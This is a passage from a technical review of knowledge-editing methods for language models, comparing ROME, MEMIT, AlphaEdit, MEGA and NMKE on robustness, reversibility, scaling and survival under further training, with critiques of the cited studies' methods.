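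MEMIT, which followed in 2023, spreads the change over several layers and fits many new facts jointly. It can insert thousands of facts in one pass (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). Later methods have mostly kept this approach and tried to limit damage to other facts.

### Installing an association in one spare neuron

Oskin tried a much smaller edit, rewriting a single neuron to make the small GPT-2-style model predict token B after token A. The pairs were chosen at random from common tokens. Oskin took the neuron that was least active on ordinary text and set its input weights to match the average state its layer receives when A is the current token. Oskin then set the neuron's write column to point along B's readout vector. The input weights and write column were both derived from the model itself, without training.

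B rose from rank 578 to rank 1 at positions where A occurred, and its rank elsewhere hardly changed (778 before, 782 after). The loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, rose by about a quarter of one percent, from 3.173 to 3.181.

Oskin also reports that the install adds about a fortieth as much loss as a rank-one update when each brings B into the top ten (0.0016 versus 0.0681). That update was a simplified version of ROME that used B's readout vector as the value. The published version, which finds the value by gradient descent, brought B to rank 1 but added 0.611 to the loss.

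These figures come from favourable settings. Oskin ran 1,176 trials with different token pairs, layers, strengths and types of component. Only 32% of the neuron edits and 10% of the attention-channel edits brought B into the top ten after A without promoting it elsewhere or raising the loss by 10%.

The installed association is also simpler than a fact because it depends on a single token. A neuron that responds to "Needle" would promote "Paris" in a text about sewing too. ROME takes its key from the model's state after it has processed "Space Needle", so the key can differ between the tower and a sewing needle. Oskin built a two-part version in which an attention head marks an earlier token and a neuron two layers later responds to the mark. At least one setting brought the wanted token into the top ten for 96% of 24 token combinations, but only 54% stayed within the 10% limit on added loss.

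Ranks and held-out loss show that the install works and does little harm at first, but not whether it would still work after more training, a thousand more installs, or a rewording that leaves out A. Each install also uses up a spare neuron.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

An edited model may return to its old answer when text before the prompt mentions that answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They put one of three kinds of text before the edited prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

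The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer. PMET and AlphaEdit are later methods in the same family as ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | New answer beats old, no added text | Old answer after Wikipedia text | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 95% | 70% | 67% | 39% |
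| AlphaEdit | 100% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

The two newer methods did worst with the Wikipedia text, reverting in over 70% of cases. These percentages measure how often a known weakness affects each method. They shouldn't be read as the rates a user should expect, because Xie and colleagues built the test from prompts that had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND (another editing method) return to the old answer. The rates also vary widely, from 27% to 73% for AlphaEdit with Wikipedia text across three models and two datasets.

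To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from a run with the added text into a run without it. When they did this at late layers, the old answer became more likely than the new one. This no longer happened when they first zeroed certain late attention layers in the run with the added text.

They then looked for individual heads whose output, read directly as scores for the vocabulary, gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. Zeroing these heads in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore help bring back the old answer, but it was still more likely than the new one after they were removed.

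Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the model's original knowledge. The heads may instead copy the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of added text contain it. The heads that Campregher and colleagues studied affect such copying. Adding text about a third answer would help separate the two explanations. If the model answered "Vancouver" after a passage about Vancouver as readily as it returned to "Toronto" in the existing tests, copying would explain most of the effect.

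The problem also affects models trained to forget. Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about 50 subjects, then searched for token strings that made it reveal those facts again. They kept 50 examples in which the model refused to answer the plain question but answered it when the string was added. Some attention heads in late layers again promoted the old answer. Removing the most relevant tenth of those heads' output directions lowered the old answer's probability from 54% to 29%.

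### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used tests that need no misleading text. In one example, an edit changes the model's answer about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They report that all nine methods they tested failed under negation on all four datasets.

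They also reversed the edit, training the model to complete the "is not" sentence and then testing it on the "is" sentence. The answer was still usually "English", so the words between the name and the answer seemed to make little difference. In another test, the edited model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. All nine methods did much worse on this than on producing the new answer.

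Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that the goal of editing is at fault. An editing method searches for the smallest change that produces a target answer, which is also how researchers construct adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The model can meet that goal without learning what the new fact means. Standard tests don't expose the problem because they rarely include cases where the new answer would be wrong.

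ROME's design offers a more specific explanation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are identical whether "is" or "is not" comes next. ROME's edit therefore writes the same vector in both cases, and only later components can respond to "not". ROME optimises that vector to make the model output "English", using no examples in which "English" would be wrong.

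The negation result is strong evidence against editing only if the original model passes the same test. If the original model also completes "is not" with "French", the edited model may have inherited its weakness with negation. The true-or-false test has a similar limit, since a model can state a fact correctly and still be poor at labelling statements about it as true or false. A fair comparison would use only facts on which the original model passes both tests.

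### Edits that do hold across prompts

Many edits still work when the prompt is reworded. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit in each of three models. On paraphrased prompts, the new answer was still more likely than the old one in 93 to 96% of cases. This is a weaker standard than the model giving the new answer, but it shows that the edits aren't tied to a single wording.

Some methods also keep working when a prompt casts doubt on the new fact. One is MEGA, introduced in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026), which steers the model's activations without changing its weights. MEGA learns a transformation that maps activations from prompts that lead to the old answer onto activations from prompts that lead to the new one. When a detector finds that a question concerns the edited fact, MEGA applies the transformation at middle and late layers.

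The table compares MEGA with ROME on 120 edits per dataset. The last two rows come from a different dataset and test whether the model can combine the new fact with another.

| Test | ROME, GPT-2 XL | MEGA, GPT-2 XL | ROME, Llama-2 7B | MEGA, Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrases | 80% | 93% | 81% | 91% |
| Doubt, version 1 | 36% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
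| Doubt, version 2 | 7% | 100% | 41% | 97% |
| Combined facts, version 1 | 22% | 28% | 20% | 7% |
| Combined facts, version 2 | 0% | 45% | 4% | 25% |

MEGA almost eliminates the problem with doubt. SAKE, an earlier steering method, also scored 92 to 99% on the doubt tests, so most of the advantage seems to come from using a detector to decide when to steer, not from MEGA's choice of layers. This success doesn't show that the model has replaced the old fact, because the original weights are intact and the old answer would return if someone switched off the steering. Cao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

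### Related facts: suppressed or erased?

If an edit fully changed the capital of France to Lyon in a model, the model would also change its answer about which river runs through the French capital. Edits rarely change related answers like this, as the low scores for combined facts show. Editing may not explain all of these failures, since Yavuz's unedited models also failed many two-step questions.

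Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, propose a deeper cause, which is that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. They tested whether removing part of an edited layer would bring the old fact back. Their tool was a mask, a list of positions in the layer's weight matrix to set to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 different edits, so it had to delete the same positions whichever fact had changed. The training had three goals:

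- The old answer should become more likely than the new one.
- The mask should delete only a small share of the weights.
- The model's predictions should stay close to those of the original model.

Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to edits it had never seen.

| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Old answer beats new | Top token matches the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
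| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. General damage to the model could make the new answer less likely, but it would be unlikely to restore the original top token so often. The mask also can't have stored each old answer, because it was trained on 3,000 other facts. So in most cases, the edited model still contained enough information to produce the old answer.

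This result is less surprising for ROME than for MEMIT. ROME changes one layer, so whatever the other layers contribute to the old fact remains. MEMIT edits several layers, but the mask deleted weights from only one of them. In GPT-2 XL, the mask deleted 0.9% of all the weights in the edited matrices.

Holmov and colleagues trace the suppression to attention. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer's logit, against a baseline of 0.13. Attention in later layers then added much more support for that answer, most of which the mask removed. Later feed-forward blocks behaved much as they did for the original fact. Cao and colleagues also found that attention in middle and late layers does most to promote the new answer, but that feed-forward blocks help to suppress the old one. The two studies therefore disagree about whether the edit changes how those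 blocks behave.

When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The masked weights therefore make editing much easier but are not strictly necessary, although the paper concludes that edits need them.

They also infer that suppression explains why edits don't spread to related questions. For example, ROME's edit to France's capital takes effect when the model reads "France" in a context that produces a key similar to the one used for the edit. A question that begins with the Eiffel Tower may never produce such a key, so the model can still retrieve "Paris" by another route. The explanation is plausible, but restoring the old answers to edited prompts doesn't test it. A more direct test would be to check whether edits that the mask can't reverse spread further than those it can.

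The same caution applies to deleting neurons, since other components may still supply the fact.

### How many edits a model can take

Each new edit can disturb earlier ones. In the two-neuron example, editing the output for the Space Needle also moved the output for another subject, by 0.6 times as much. One such side effect might not change an answer, but thousands could add up to more than the answer's margin.

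AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by collecting the keys of facts to preserve and allowing only weight changes that don't alter the output for those keys. For instance, to preserve the subject with activations 0 and 3, it would leave the second neuron's column unchanged and move the first by 0.5. "Space Needle" still gets the full change (2 × 0.5 = 1), and the preserved subject gets none.

If the experimenter also wants to preserve the subject with activations −1 and 2, no allowed change is left, because any change to the first column would affect that subject. In general, a layer with *n* neurons can meet at most *n* independent exact requirements, counting both preserved facts and new ones. AlphaEdit collects its keys from a sample of text, so it doesn't guarantee that facts outside the sample will be preserved.

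Suresh and Hariharan confirmed AlphaEdit's main published scores at 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99% of the edits, but the score on neighbouring facts, which the edits should have left unchanged, fell from 89% to 69%. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed the model's general abilities and its refusal of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent across newer models, some of which have a different internal layout from the one it was designed for.

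Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, found that AlphaEdit failed much earlier. They compared it with their own method, NMKE, which applies a similar update but only to neurons that support the right answer on many prompts or support it strongly on at least one. The table shows the success rate of the edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | NMKE |
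|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 99% | 95% |
| 500 | 1% | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 93% | 95% |
| 1,500 | 4% | 4% | 62% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 3% | 32% | 94% |

ROME and MEMIT had collapsed by 100 edits, and AlphaEdit declined sharply between 1,000 and 1,500. NMKE was slightly worse at 10 edits but held up best over the full range. Its score for leaving other facts unchanged still fell from 95% at 10 edits to 71% at 2,000, while AlphaEdit's fell from 97% to 6%.

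After 2,000 edits on the same type of question, AlphaEdit succeeded 94% of the time in the reproduction but only 32% of the time here. The studies used different versions of Llama-3-8B and may have grouped the edits differently. Adding 2,000 facts takes 20 updates in batches of 100, but 2,000 updates if they are added one at a time. Any claim that a method still works after a certain number of edits should therefore state the model and the batch size.

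Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the accumulated damage to changes in neurons unrelated to the edited facts. To show how much some neurons matter, they removed 10 that were active across several subjects in Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.2%. Removing 10 neurons specific to those questions lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

They take this as evidence that a small set of neurons holds much of the model's knowledge. But guessing among four options would give 25%, and after the removal the model often wrote brackets or meaningless symbols instead of an answer. The 10 neurons may be necessary for writing a sensible answer on any subject. This is still a good reason to avoid disturbing them during editing.

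### Further training

None of these tests trained the model on more text after the edit. Holmov and colleagues cite a study of whether edits survive such training, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle describes the coexistence of editing and later adaptation as "fragile". *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) examined the removal of neurons and reached the conclusion in its title.

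The arithmetic of training shows how a deleted neuron can recover. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. For a neuron's write column, summed over the positions in the text,

gradient = activation × gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output.

Setting the write column to zero doesn't make this gradient zero, because the neuron still activates. If the training text contains the deleted fact, the first update can start to rebuild the column. If the experimenter also sets the neuron's input weights to zero, and the model has no bias terms, the neuron no longer activates and the write column gets no gradient. The input weights' gradient depends on the write column, which is zero, so they get no gradient either, and ordinary training can't restore the neuron.

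Even so, permanently deleting a neuron may not permanently remove what it did, because other neurons can learn the fact. The deletion doesn't remove the fact from the training data or prevent the rest of the model from using it.

Edits made by rewriting weights can also be undone. Holmov and colleagues restored most of the old answers by deleting between 5 and 15% of the weights in one layer, so a modest amount of training on text that states the old fact might have a similar effect. Training on unrelated text could also weaken an edit, since many facts share the same neurons, but it seems less likely to restore the old answer.

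A useful test would be to train the edited model on text that states the old fact and, separately, on text that never mentions it. The experimenter should record the margin between the new and old answers throughout training, not only whether the answer flips. A second model that never knew the fact should receive the same training. If the edited model learns the fact much faster than the second model, the edit probably failed to remove part of it.
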